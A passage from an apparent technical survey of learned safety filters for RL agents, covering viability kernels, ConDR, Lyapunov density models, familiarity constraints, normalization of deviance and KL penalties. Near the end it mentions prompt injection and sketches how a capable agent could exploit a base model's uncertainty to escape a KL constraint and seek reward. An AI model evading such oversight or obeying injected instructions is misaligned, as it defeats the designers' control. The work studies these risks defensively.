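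The factor γᵀ causes the difficulty. With γ = 0.99 and a failure 1,000 steps away, γᵀ is about 1/23,000, so the penalty must be very large to have any influence on the mistake that caused the failure. In one example, a robot on a shelf has a badly chosen reward that is negative while it drives along the shelf and positive while it falls. The formula for this robot requires a penalty of about 4.4 if the fall lasts as long as the time constant of the discounting, and more than 295 if it lasts five times as long.

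The penalty needed also depends on the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns a reward only for reaching its target orbit, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns a reward for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty must be about 111 times the reward, because it has to outweigh the reward for states from which the satellite can no longer avoid failure, such as passing through the right height much too fast. With no reward and any positive penalty, the value is zero throughout the kernel and negative outside it, so ordinary reinforcement learning can in principle recover the kernel too.

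The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and an exact value function. A neural network breaks the second assumption, because adjusting its values outside the kernel also changes its values inside. It is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case. The result also doesn't apply to rules that permit a small risk of failure. In one example, the best policy within the permitted risk takes a dangerous action 10% of the time. Only one penalty makes that policy optimal, and it does so by making the agent indifferent between taking the dangerous action and avoiding it, so always taking it is equally optimal.

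### Keeping many actions open

A policy that stays just inside the kernel is safe only as long as nothing disturbs it. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that *entropy regularisation*, a common training technique, keeps agents further from the kernel's edge. It gives the agent a bonus for spreading its choices over many actions. A parameter called the temperature sets the size of the bonus.

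The bonus has this effect because an agent limited to viable actions can't choose very randomly where few actions are viable. With four viable actions, the entropy of its choice can reach ln 4, or about 1.39. Beside a cliff, where one of the four leads over the edge, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10. The agent can earn less of the bonus there, so it prefers routes that keep more actions viable for longer.

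In practice the agent has to use a penalty to learn which actions are fatal, and the exact result for penalties then no longer holds. An entropy-regularised policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. A large enough penalty can still make the probability of each fatal action as small as the designer wants. Above some finite penalty, an agent that always takes the policy's most likely action is completely safe.

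Three experiments show both the benefit and the price:

- In a grid world with a cliff, higher temperatures produced routes further from the edge, which took longer to reach the goal. If the temperature was too high, the agent might never get there. Any fixed penalty also stopped working once the temperature was high enough.
- A pendulum earned its reward for leaning towards 40 degrees, an angle from which its motor was too weak to recover. The trained agents leaned towards the target but stopped short of it. Those trained at higher temperatures stayed more upright and withstood stronger random disturbances.
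- A simulated one-legged hopping robot also withstood stronger disturbances after training at higher temperatures, but it hopped more slowly. Some training runs produced a robot that simply stood still.

The robots faced disturbances only in testing, so their training hadn't prepared them for these particular shocks. So far, the link between entropy and robustness has only been observed in a few small systems, and no theorem supports it. A rule that rewards keeping options open can also make an agent too cautious, as the motionless hopper shows.

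### Which way learned estimates err

Neural networks make errors in both directions, so a learned estimate of the kernel is usually neither an inner nor an outer approximation. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured this for DeepReach, a widely used method that trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation and penalises errors in either direction equally. In two aircraft-avoidance problems with known solutions, the value function it learned was too high in about a third of states in one and about half in the other.

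Givens and colleagues' own method, ConDR, trains the network to underestimate the value by a small margin, and penalises overestimates more heavily. In the same two problems, the network's value was at or below the true one in 96% and 99% of states. They prove that the exact solution of ConDR's equation would be an inner approximation for the chosen time horizon. The trained network only comes close to that solution, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

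Small errors mattered a great deal. In the three-variable aircraft problem, DeepReach labelled only 0.22% of the unsafe states as safe. Yet in 4.6% of runs, a filter built on it let the aircraft collide with a pursuer that always headed straight for it, although escape was possible from every starting state. Aircraft collided in 17.8% of runs without a filter and in none with ConDR. Bad evasive actions may explain some of DeepReach's collisions, but filters are also needed most near the boundary, where their errors are.

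One variant omitted the term that stops the network from being too cautious, and training produced an estimate that classified every state as unsafe. The resulting safe set was empty. An empty set is technically an inner approximation, since it contains no doomed states, but it is useless for the induction because the agent never starts inside it. The filter replaced every action with an evasive manoeuvre from a network that had not learned how to evade, and aircraft collided in 35% of runs, twice as often as with no filter.

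Givens and colleagues also ran larger problems, with three vehicles and with a quadrotor drone. This table gives collision rates from starting states that nobody had checked were viable, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable:

| System | Variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative positions | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Two aircraft, absolute positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
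| Three vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

ConDR intervened about as often as DeepReach, except on the quadrotor, where it overrode 1.4% of steps compared with DeepReach's 0.6%. Its caution therefore added few interventions, but many of the quadrotor's collisions still happened.

Checking a finished network is hard. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) notes that training on the discounted backup does not certify that the result is safe, even if the filter works well in practice. Formal verification can search for states where a network violates the required conditions, but *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) observes that in high-dimensional systems such a search may cover only a small part of the region where the errors lie. Givens and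 colleagues instead sample 200,000 random points, which lets them say with 99.9% confidence how large the violations are on 99% of the space they sampled. This guarantee does not cover the other 1%, and an agent pursuing a goal may visit those states more often than random sampling would.

### How large a system the methods can handle

Learned methods have handled far more variables than grids can. Lee and colleagues tested theirs on a 13-variable quadrotor and on a system with 40 variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate values on benchmarks with up to 80 variables, and applies its method to small racing cars whose observations contain more than 16,000 numbers.

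These figures need careful interpretation. Evaluators often can't compute the true answer for large systems, so they count collisions or compare methods with each other. Givens and colleagues, for example, couldn't compute it for systems with nine or more variables. Lee and colleagues note that measures based on the volume of the safe set can miss errors at its boundary. The number of inputs is also a poor guide to difficulty. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, but a car's situation on a track may depend on only a few quantities.

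Nakamura and colleagues' method comes closest to what an open-ended agent needs, because it handles failures that nobody can write down as a formula. Their robot arm has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. They train a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers (544 in their simulations) and predicts how actions will change them. A second network learns from labelled images which of these states are failures, and the discounted backup then runs entirely on the world model's predictions. In their quantitative tests, the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a base policy trained by imitation. On the real arm, it corrected a human operator's movements when they would have caused a spill.

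Even a perfect solution to this problem would be safe only in the world model's predictions, which depend on what its training data covered. In one experiment, Nakamura and colleagues limited each imagined run to 25 steps, because longer ones risked drifting into situations unlike anything in the data.

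## Keeping an agent to familiar states

Nakamura and colleagues could build their filter because people can recognise spilled sweets in a photograph. For many jobs, nobody can say in advance what failure would look like, but there is a record of an agent or a person doing the job without trouble. A *familiarity constraint* keeps an agent to states and actions that are common in such data. Designers then don't have to specify the failure set, but the constraint also forbids harmless states and actions that are rare in the data and permits any hazard that is common in it.

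### Why unfamiliar states are risky

Training adjusts a learned model until its predictions fit the data, but does not constrain its predictions elsewhere. Planning makes this worse, because a planner searches for the actions that the model rates most highly, and some of those ratings may be high only because the model is wrong. Suppose a model of the car was trained on drives at up to 15 m/s, and wrongly predicts that the car could stop from 40 m/s within 20 metres. A planner told to get close to the wall quickly will choose 40 m/s because of that error. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem model exploitation.

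Robots that take instructions in plain language still do much worse in unfamiliar conditions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) tested several models that control such robots on simulated tasks after changing what they saw, for example by moving the camera or adding sensor noise. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by an average of 37.6 percentage points, and UniVLA's by 52.3. A newer system, described in *World Pilot* (2026), still loses 10 to 20 points on real robots in unfamiliar settings.

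Language models have a similar weakness. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gave a language model step-by-step plans for arithmetic problems. When a plan used operations the model had practised in training, the model was much more accurate than when it answered directly. Equally correct plans that used unpractised operations lowered its accuracy, often below what it achieved with no plan. So an agent can fail at a sound plan because the steps are new to it.

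Familiarity constraints come mostly from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) still names *distribution shift* as a key challenge there, meaning that the learned policy may run into states and actions that the record barely covers. Because the agent can't experiment while learning, it can't find out when it has overrated an action.

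Suppose the record contains 1,000 uses of one tool, with an average reward of 0.8, and three uses of another, with an average of 1.0. If the agent can experiment, it should try the second tool, since it would soon learn whether those three uses were lucky. If it has to commit now, it should mark the second tool down for lack of evidence. Subtracting 1/√n from the average of n uses gives 0.77 for the first tool and 0.42 for the second, so the agent picks the first. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the underlying principle that optimism leads an agent away from its data while pessimism keeps it within them. The drawback is that a pessimistic learner is guaranteed to match only the policies that the data cover well.

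When developers train language models on human preferences, they apply a mild familiarity constraint by adding a penalty, called KL regularisation, for moving away from an earlier version of the model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) analyses this as an offline learning problem and finds the usual penalty too weak. Where data are thin, the model can still learn to exploit errors in its estimate of what people prefer.

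### A threshold on density

To apply a familiarity constraint, a designer needs a *density model*, a learned estimate P(s, a) of how common it is in the data to take action a in state s. The simplest constraint is a *density threshold*, which allows an action only if

P(s, a) ≥ c

for some chosen level c. Kang and colleagues note that many earlier methods limited agents in roughly this way. They also point out that a density above the threshold doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions there are right.

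Kang explains in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (2022) that a threshold on how familiar each action must be has the same flaw as a rule against colliding on the next step. An agent can meet the threshold at every step and still reach a state where no familiar action is left.

Kang and colleagues construct an example in which the threshold fails even though the agent knows the dynamics and the data distribution perfectly. The state is a whole number, and each action adds a number to it. The data come from a game that starts at 0 and lasts three moves. In half of the recorded games, the player moves left twice, to −2, and then stays there. In the other half, the player moves right twice, to 2, and then adds a random whole number from 0 to 99. The five state-action pairs (0, −1), (−1, −1), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) each have density 1/6. The remaining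 1/6 is spread over 100 actions at state 2, so each of those has density 1/600.

An agent now plays the game with a reward equal to its action, so it prefers to move right. It plans two steps ahead, requires a density of at least 1/6 on both steps, takes the first step and plans again. From 0, going left twice and going right twice both meet the threshold, so the agent goes right because that earns more.

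Once the agent is at state 1, it can no longer avoid low densities. The only action in the data there is another step to the right, and at state 2 every action has a density of 1/600 or less. If the agent stays at 2, the density remains 1/600 forever. Any other move from 2 either leads to a state that isn't in the data or is itself missing from the data. If the agent had gone left at the start and stayed at −2, it would have kept a density of 1/6 forever.

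A planner that looked three steps ahead would notice the drop and go left. But Kang and colleagues prove that for every planning horizon, some dataset misleads the planner in this way, and that the final density can be arbitrarily low. Moving state 2 further away is enough to create the trap. They note that planners of this type typically looked 10 or 20 steps ahead, a horizon about 150 times shorter than the whole task. Looking much further takes more computation, and the model's errors accumulate along the way.

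### The Lyapunov density model

Kang and colleagues instead judge an action by the lowest density the agent will have to pass through afterward if it does its best to stay in familiar states. In the game, this density is 1/6 for the first step left and 1/600 for the first step right. An agent that has these two numbers can choose correctly without looking ahead.

They work with negative logarithms, so that rarer actions have higher values: −log(1/6) is about 1.79 and −log(1/600) about 6.40. A *Lyapunov density model* is a function G of states and actions that satisfies two conditions:

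1. After any action a in any state s, there is a next action a′ for which G is no higher than before: G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).
2. G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a) everywhere.

The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to show that a system can stay near a resting point. Such a function assigns an energy to each state, and there is always an action that keeps the energy from rising. The first condition gives G the same property, and the second ties G to the data by allowing low values only where the density is high.

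The main theorem follows from these conditions. For any level c, the pairs (s, a) with G(s, a) ≤ −log c form a *sublevel set*. This set is control-invariant, and every pair in it has a density of at least c. It is control-invariant because, by the first condition, every pair in the set has a next action that stays in it, so the induction for viable actions works here too. The density bound follows from the second condition.

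Many functions satisfy both conditions, including very high ones that forbid almost everything. The least restrictive is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of ( max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(sₜ, aₜ) ).

The formula scores each possible continuation by its rarest pair, then takes the score of the continuation whose rarest pair is the most common. Kang and colleagues prove that the sublevel set at −log c is the largest control-invariant set containing only pairs with a density of at least c. Every pair in any such set has a continuation whose density never drops below c, so its value is at most −log c and it is already in the sublevel set.

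To compute G, start with −log P(s, a) for every pair and repeatedly apply the *backup operator*

G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′) }.

The value of a pair goes up if even the best next action has a higher value. Two passes are enough for the game. Converted back into densities, the results are:

| State and action | Density in the data | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
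| (0, −1), (−1, −1) and (−2, 0) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| (0, 1) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/600 |
| (1, 1) | 1/6 | 1/600 | 1/600 |
| (2, 0) | 1/600 | 1/600 | 1/600 |
| (2, 1) to (2, 99) | 1/600 | 0 | 0 |

The first pass marks down the step from 1 to 2, and the second marks down the step from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 1/6, the agent may now only go left.

### The viability kernel of the familiar region

This is the same computation as the one for the safety value V. Count every pair with a density below c as a failure, and use log P(s, a) − log c as the margin. The safety value is then

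V(s, a) = −log c − G(s, a),

which is at least zero exactly when G(s, a) ≤ −log c. So the sublevel set is the viability kernel of the familiar region, written in terms of state-action pairs. An agent that keeps to it takes only viable actions, if "failure" means leaving the familiar region.

One function G contains the kernels for every threshold c, so an operator can make the agent more or less cautious by changing c, without retraining it. Changing an ordinary failure set usually requires computing the kernel again.

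The share of the familiar region that belongs to its kernel depends on how the data were produced. Kang and colleagues show this with a simple two-variable system that spirals outwards if left alone. They computed G exactly on a grid of about four million cells, which took a minute on a laptop. When the data came from random actions centred on doing nothing, the densest region had almost no kernel, because the system drifts out of that region when it does next to nothing. Most of the densest region was in the kernel when the data came from a noisy controller that steered the system back to the centre. A familiarity constraint therefore works best with data from an agent that was already keeping itself stable.

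### Learning the function from data

For most systems the designer knows neither the density nor the dynamics, and must learn G from recorded steps. Kang and colleagues first train a density model, then train a network for G by applying the backup to the recorded steps, while a second network learns to propose the most familiar next action. Because G is also a learned model, it can be wrong about exactly the actions it is supposed to detect, so they add a training term that raises G for actions outside the data.

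Kang and colleagues also bound the error of the learned function, averaged over the data. Training uses a discount factor γ, as in the safety methods. The bound has two parts. One shrinks towards zero as training goes on. The other is the error the network makes in fitting a single update, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) and by a *recoverability factor* R. They define R as the largest factor by which an agent can raise the density from where it starts. In the game R is 100, because an agent at state 2 could jump back to 0 and go left.

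The proof seems to contain a slip, because the step that uses R needs a limit on how far the density can fall, which is the opposite of what R measures. Among pairs that the data cover, the two are equal if the agent can always retrace its steps, but many systems don't allow that. The bound is more useful as a guide to what makes learning hard than as a number to rely on. Learning is harder when the density swings widely along a path and when there is a long future to account for.

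The discount also weakens the guarantee over time. With γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 1/6, the guaranteed density falls to about 1/130 after 100 steps, even with perfect training, and is nearly zero after 500. Removing the discount eliminates this decay, but the proof then requires the system to eventually settle into a region where G and the density model agree. Learning errors also weaken the bound more at lax thresholds, because the bound divides them by c. However, the comparable bound for a plain density threshold gives no protection beyond the planning horizon.

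### Experiments

Kang and colleagues tried the method on three simulated tasks. A one-legged robot had to hop to a target position, a lunar lander had to touch down on a given pad, and a controller had to keep a patient's blood glucose near a set level by giving insulin. The datasets contained 1 million to 8.5 million steps, recorded from controllers that were already good at similar tasks, with noise added to the hopper's and lander's actions.

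In each task, a planner sampled between 1,000 and 8,000 random actions, discarded those that broke a constraint and took the one with the highest predicted reward. If every action broke the constraint, a fallback policy chose the action instead. The planner's constraint was a Lyapunov density model, a density threshold or a limit on how much five separately trained dynamics models could disagree. A fourth version had no constraint. Each version ran with five random seeds.

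The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. The density threshold and the disagreement limit both helped, and the Lyapunov density model did best in all three tasks. To make the comparison fair, Kang and colleagues used each method's best threshold. They also added up the rewards over a range of thresholds, in case one method depended more than the others on a well-chosen threshold.

The threshold made a large difference. At a lax setting, the hopper exploited errors in its model and fell over. At a medium setting, it hopped to the target. At a strict setting, it stood still and made no progress on the task. Standing still kept it among familiar states because the experts in the data sometimes stopped too. Some of Massiani and colleagues' hoppers also ended up standing still after training that rewarded them for keeping options open. Kang and colleagues describe the threshold as a knob that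 trades protection against model error for the freedom to do the task, but they give no rule for setting it in advance.

Two details of the set-up make the result less general than it looks. First, the planner planned only one step ahead, where a density threshold is weakest, so a baseline that planned ten steps ahead might have come closer to the method's performance. Second, for the hopper and the lander, Kang and colleagues labelled the states in which a run ended in failure as having very low density, to make training more reliable. In those two tasks, the method therefore used information about which states were failures as well as familiarity. Only the glucose task tested familiarity alone.

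### From simulated hoppers to generalist robots

The 2022 work has had several successors, mostly in robotics. The first step was to make the idea work with camera images. In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) trained a filter only on images from safe demonstrations. In a driving simulator, a controller that drove straight ahead spent 81% of the time in collision with a wall. The filter reduced this to 1.6%. The strictest density threshold they tried reduced it only to 8.8%, even though that method had access to the car's true state and changed the driving commands far more.

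Castañeda and colleagues state that their filter does not guarantee invariance. It also depends on the demanding assumption that the demonstrations never enter a state from which failure is inevitable. Whoever records the data must therefore stay inside the viability kernel without having computed it.

Filters that plan with a world model can also miss danger because the model may predict a familiar state when the agent is heading for an unfamiliar one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car about to enter an area that the training data did not cover. The model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place. The predicted state looked familiar, and only the move that led to it was strange. In a test on this kind of car, a filter that checked only the density of predicted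 states recognised 56% of the unsafe states, while one that checked whether several networks predicted similar results for each move recognised 95%.

Seo and colleagues count a move as unfamiliar if the networks disagree by more than a threshold, which they set so that only a small, chosen share of held-out familiar runs would exceed it. They then add the unfamiliar moves to the known failures and compute a safety value for the combined failure set, much as Nakamura and colleagues did for spills. Their main simulation has a robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

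| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Familiarity only, from successful runs | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| Known failures and a density estimate | 24% | 10% | 27.9% |
| Known failures and disagreement between networks | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

A filter based on familiarity alone did about as well as one that could recognize a toppled block, which is encouraging for jobs where nobody can describe failure. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but the combined filter overrode more than a third of the robot's steps, and one run in five still failed. Seo and colleagues also had a real robot arm play Jenga, the game of pulling blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down, and the tower fell less often with their filter than with one that used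 only the labelled failures.

A fixed threshold doesn't adjust when the world model is less accurate than expected. *When World Models Lie* (2026) therefore compares each prediction with what the robot observes next and makes the filter more cautious when the errors grow.

Other researchers let the robot drift and then bring it back. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) measures how far the robot's current view is from the nearest one in expert demonstrations. If the distance is too large, it adjusts the next action so that the predicted view moves closer. On ten simulated tasks with written instructions, this raised a single policy's success rate from 65% to 75%. On a real robot that had to fit a belt around two pulleys, the success rate rose from 55% to 75% over 40 trials. Sun and Song say the method corrects only small, recent deviations and needs a separate dynamics model for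 each set of tasks. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) applies the approach to general-purpose robot models without retraining them. It detects unfamiliar states from the model's internal signals and plans a way back to the last familiar point, so that the robot keeps its progress.

The most direct extension of the Lyapunov density model is for agents built on transformers, the type of network behind language models. In *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, Han, Kim and Lee (2026) have such an agent predict several possible futures before it acts. They keep the segments that satisfy a Lyapunov condition and feed them back to the agent as examples to continue from, which changes its behaviour without retraining. On simulated control tasks, this cut failures and safety costs by up to half without lowering the reward. But the method estimates familiarity from the agent's own predictions, so an agent with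 a mistaken picture of the world may count its own mistakes as familiar.

Adding data may sometimes work better than restricting the agent. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) compared methods that make learning from a fixed dataset more stable with methods that cover more states, and found that wider coverage made robots more robust. Even recordings of random behaviour helped more than recordings of nearly expert behaviour. A robot can safely move at random in a laboratory, but an agent with access to a production database can't collect random experience in the same way. None of these successors controls an agent that runs commands or edits files. The closest equivalent for such agents is a much simpler density model, a count of how often each situation appears in their logs.

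## When familiar states are hazardous

A count of how often a situation appears in an agent's logs measures the agent's experience with it, not its danger. Suppose a coding agent maintains a company's database. Anything it might do falls into one of four cases:

| Case | Example | Familiarity constraint | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | Reading a table | Allows it | Yes |
| Familiar and hazardous | Changing the live database without testing the change | Allows it | No |
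| Unfamiliar and safe | Building a test copy of the database for the first time | Forbids it | No |
| Unfamiliar and hazardous | Running a deletion tool for the first time | Forbids it | Yes |

An action is "hazardous" here if it carries more risk of failure, immediately or later, than the designers would accept if they knew about it. Because the constraint permits only what the agent has done before, it lets the agent keep making untested changes to the live database and stops it from building the copy that would make the work safer.

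Adjusting the threshold can't fix both errors. Lowering it far enough to allow the test copy also allows any hazardous action that is equally rare. Raising it blocks the rarest actions first, so a common hazard is among the last to be blocked.

### Rare hazards and clean logs

A familiar hazard can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose each untested change destroys data with probability 1 in 10,000. The chance that 5,000 changes pass without an accident is

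(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%.

So the log will probably be clean. If the company then lets many copies of the agent make a million further changes, it should expect about 100 accidents.

In the other 39% of cases the log contains an accident, but a constraint based only on density will usually still allow the action, because one bad outcome among 5,000 visits hardly changes how common the visits are. To exclude the action, the designers would have to label the accident as a failure, and the constraint would then rely on more than familiarity.

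If the risk of an accident is p per visit, the probability of n visits without an accident is about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. By the usual 95% standard, n accident-free visits therefore rule out risks above about 3/n. After 5,000 such visits, the risk could still be as high as 6 in 10,000, or 600 accidents per million visits. To rule out an expected toll of more than one accident in the next million visits, the designers would need about three million accident-free ones. In general, the record has to be about three times as long as the use it is meant to justify, and it has to come from the same conditions.

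An edited log is even less useful for judging risk. If designers keep only the successful runs, as Castañeda and colleagues did for their driving filter, the data will contain no accidents, however high the risk was.

### How invariance traps the agent

The Lyapunov density model identifies the actions after which an agent can remain in familiar states forever. If those states are hazardous, an agent that relies on this guarantee never stops taking the risk. If each visit carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident, the agent has a 37% chance of avoiding one over 10,000 visits and less than a 1% chance over 50,000.

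An agent may also have to pass through an unfamiliar state to leave a hazardous one. Suppose the database agent's log contains 8,000 steps. In the first 5,000, it changed the live database directly. Then an engineer told it to build a test copy, which took one step, and in the remaining 2,999 it tried every change on the copy first. Direct changes have a density of about 0.63, tested changes about 0.37, and building the copy 1/8,000.

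The company now installs the agent, with a threshold of 1/100, on a system that has no test copy. Both ways of working are familiar, and the agent could continue with either indefinitely. But it starts in the hazardous one, and the only step to the safer one is below the threshold, so it keeps changing the live database directly. If a worried operator raises the threshold to 1/2, the rule also forbids tested changes and allows only the hazardous action.

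A plain density threshold would also forbid building the copy. But an agent under a plain threshold sometimes runs out of familiar actions and has to do something new, which might take it out of the hazardous region. The Lyapunov density model is designed to keep the agent from running out of familiar actions.

Its definition also assumes that each action in a given state has exactly one outcome. An action that goes well 9,999 times and badly once violates this assumption, unless the state includes whatever detail determines the outcome.

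The experiments with the model could not have revealed the problem. Kang and colleagues had no objective way to tell whether a run had left the data distribution, so they used the failure rate as a proxy, reasoning that their data were concentrated in states where the agent had not failed. That was reasonable for their hoppers and landers, because competent controllers had produced the data, but to use this proxy they had to assume that familiar states are safe. They describe their aim as keeping learned controllers reliable, and treat satisfying physical safety constraints as a separate problem. The assumption becomes a problem when someone uses their method as a general rule of caution.

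### Normalization of deviance

People make the same mistake. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and coined the term *normalization of deviance*. Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance* quotes a definition of the term, in which people in an organisation become so used to breaking their own safety rules that they stop seeing it as a breach, although outsiders still do.

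Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for erosion of the seals, but hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights, and the shuttles had still come back. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how officials took those flights as evidence that it was safe to fly again. He compares this to taking comfort from having survived the first shot in Russian roulette.

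NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle on any flight at roughly 1 in 100, and its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 79% chance of 24 flights without a loss, so the shuttle's record was not enough to determine which estimate was correct. The history of other rockets was more informative, because 121 of nearly 2,900 flights with solid-fuel rockets had failed.

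Feynman also found that standards had slipped. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a seal failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for. The civil aviation authority counted any crack in the engines' turbine blades as a failure, but NASA came to count only a complete fracture. In viability terms, NASA had shrunk its failure set, and by its new definition no engine had ever failed.

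Vaughan found that at each review of the seals, reviewers compared them with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard moved a little each time. Designers would build the same drift into a familiarity constraint if they kept retraining its density model on the agent's own logs. Every hazardous action that happened to go well would make the next one look more familiar. NASA's staff could see that the seals were eroded and had to find reasons to accept them. A density model measures only how common erosion is, so after enough flights with eroded seals, it would class erosion as normal.

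Since 2025, several writers have applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison (2025) discusses an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about companies that let language models take consequential actions. Most of the time this goes well, and according to Rehberger the companies then relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". He is particularly concerned about *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The arithmetic for rare hazards is too optimistic here because it assumes a constant risk. An attacker can wait until the agent has access to something valuable, so even a million clean visits before the first attack are very weak evidence of the risk afterwards.

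*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies the idea to developers. It argues that where no mature safety standard exists, common industry practice becomes the baseline, and that this drift can happen without anyone intending harm. The paper argues by analogy and doesn't measure how often such drift leads to accidents. But a familiarity constraint depends on the logs of deployed agents mostly recording safe practice, and the paper gives a reason to doubt that they do.

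### Density depends on how the data are recorded

The cases so far assume that the constraint measures familiarity correctly, which is hard to guarantee. Researchers had noticed that density models trained on one set of pictures, such as photographs of animals and vehicles, often failed to flag pictures from a very different set, such as house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this problem can remain even when the density model is perfect, so errors in the learned densities, which many had blamed, are not the only possible cause.

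The density of continuous data depends on the units. Suppose a car brakes at 8 m/s², and the data in its driving log are twice as dense near 16 m/s as near 4 m/s. If the log recorded stopping distance, v²/16, instead of speed, this would reverse. One extra metre per second adds about half a metre of stopping distance near 4 m/s but about 2 metres near 16 m/s, so the data points near 16 m/s are spread four times as thinly as those near 4 m/s. In the new units, the data are only half as dense at 16 m/s as at 4 m/s. The driving hasn't changed, but a rule that forbids states below a density threshold could now forbid 16 m/s and allow 4 m/s, even though 16 m/s was the more familiar speed in the original units.

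The general rule for an invertible change of variable z = g(x) is

density of z = density of x ÷ |g′(x)|.

Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of representation can produce almost any ranking of points by density. Let p be a density that is positive everywhere on a region without dents or holes, and let s be any continuous score that stays above some positive number. They stretch one coordinate at each point by the factor p/s. This divides the density by the same factor, so the new density is p ÷ (p/s), which equals s. If s is high for anomalies and low for normal points, a perfect density model will rank them the wrong way round. They also prove that with two or more variables, a change of representation can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution.

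One of their examples is a generated image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black, with about one in a thousand white. A person would pick out the white pixels as the odd ones. But the white pixels are all almost the same colour, while the dark ones are spread over a thousand times as many shades, so both groups have the same density. Density-based methods flag only one shade of dark grey, which is hard to tell apart from the other dark pixels.

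One remedy is to divide the density by that of a background distribution, which describes what data look like in general. A change of units multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, the designers must then specify the background, which amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed. A familiarity constraint was attractive because it seemed to avoid such guesses.

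The proofs concern continuous data, whereas an agent's commands are discrete. Le Lan and Dinh point out that discrete data involve a similar choice, because somebody has to decide which inputs count as the same. A log model that groups actions by command name may have 5,000 entries for "delete a file", but if it also distinguishes the folder and the user, it may have none for the deletion that the agent is about to carry out. Both counts are correct. Density methods can still work, and they helped Kang and colleagues' hoppers, but their success depends on a choice of representation that the designers have to justify for each task.

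### Staying close to an imitator

The KL penalty on language models measures familiarity by comparing the agent with a base model, which has learned to imitate human text. It uses the *KL divergence*,

KL(π‖β) = average of log( π(a)/β(a) ) over the agent's actions,

where π(a) and β(a) are the probabilities that the agent and the base model give to action a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A total budget of 10 nats is enough to turn something that the base model does in one episode out of 22,000 (e¹⁰) into something that the agent does every time.

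*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting a capable agent's divergence from a base model is a weak constraint, because the base model only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose a human demonstrator never deletes a live database, but the imitator is uncertain about this and gives deletion a probability of 1%. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats, so the imitation is good. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and deletes the database 1% of the time. The agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, because it sometimes does what the demonstrator never does.

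Their main theorem shows how an agent can exploit this uncertainty. They model the imitator as Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that gives every computer program that might describe the demonstrator an initial weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits.

1. Take an event E that has never happened.
2. For every program that describes the demonstrator, there is a variant that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the agent's reward as well as it can.
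3. The variant needs only Δ more bits, to describe E, the reward and some bookkeeping, so its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
4. Since E has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions, and the data can't lower the variant's weight relative to the original.
5. Once E happens, the imitator therefore gives reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ), and the agent can switch to it for a single payment of about Δ bits.

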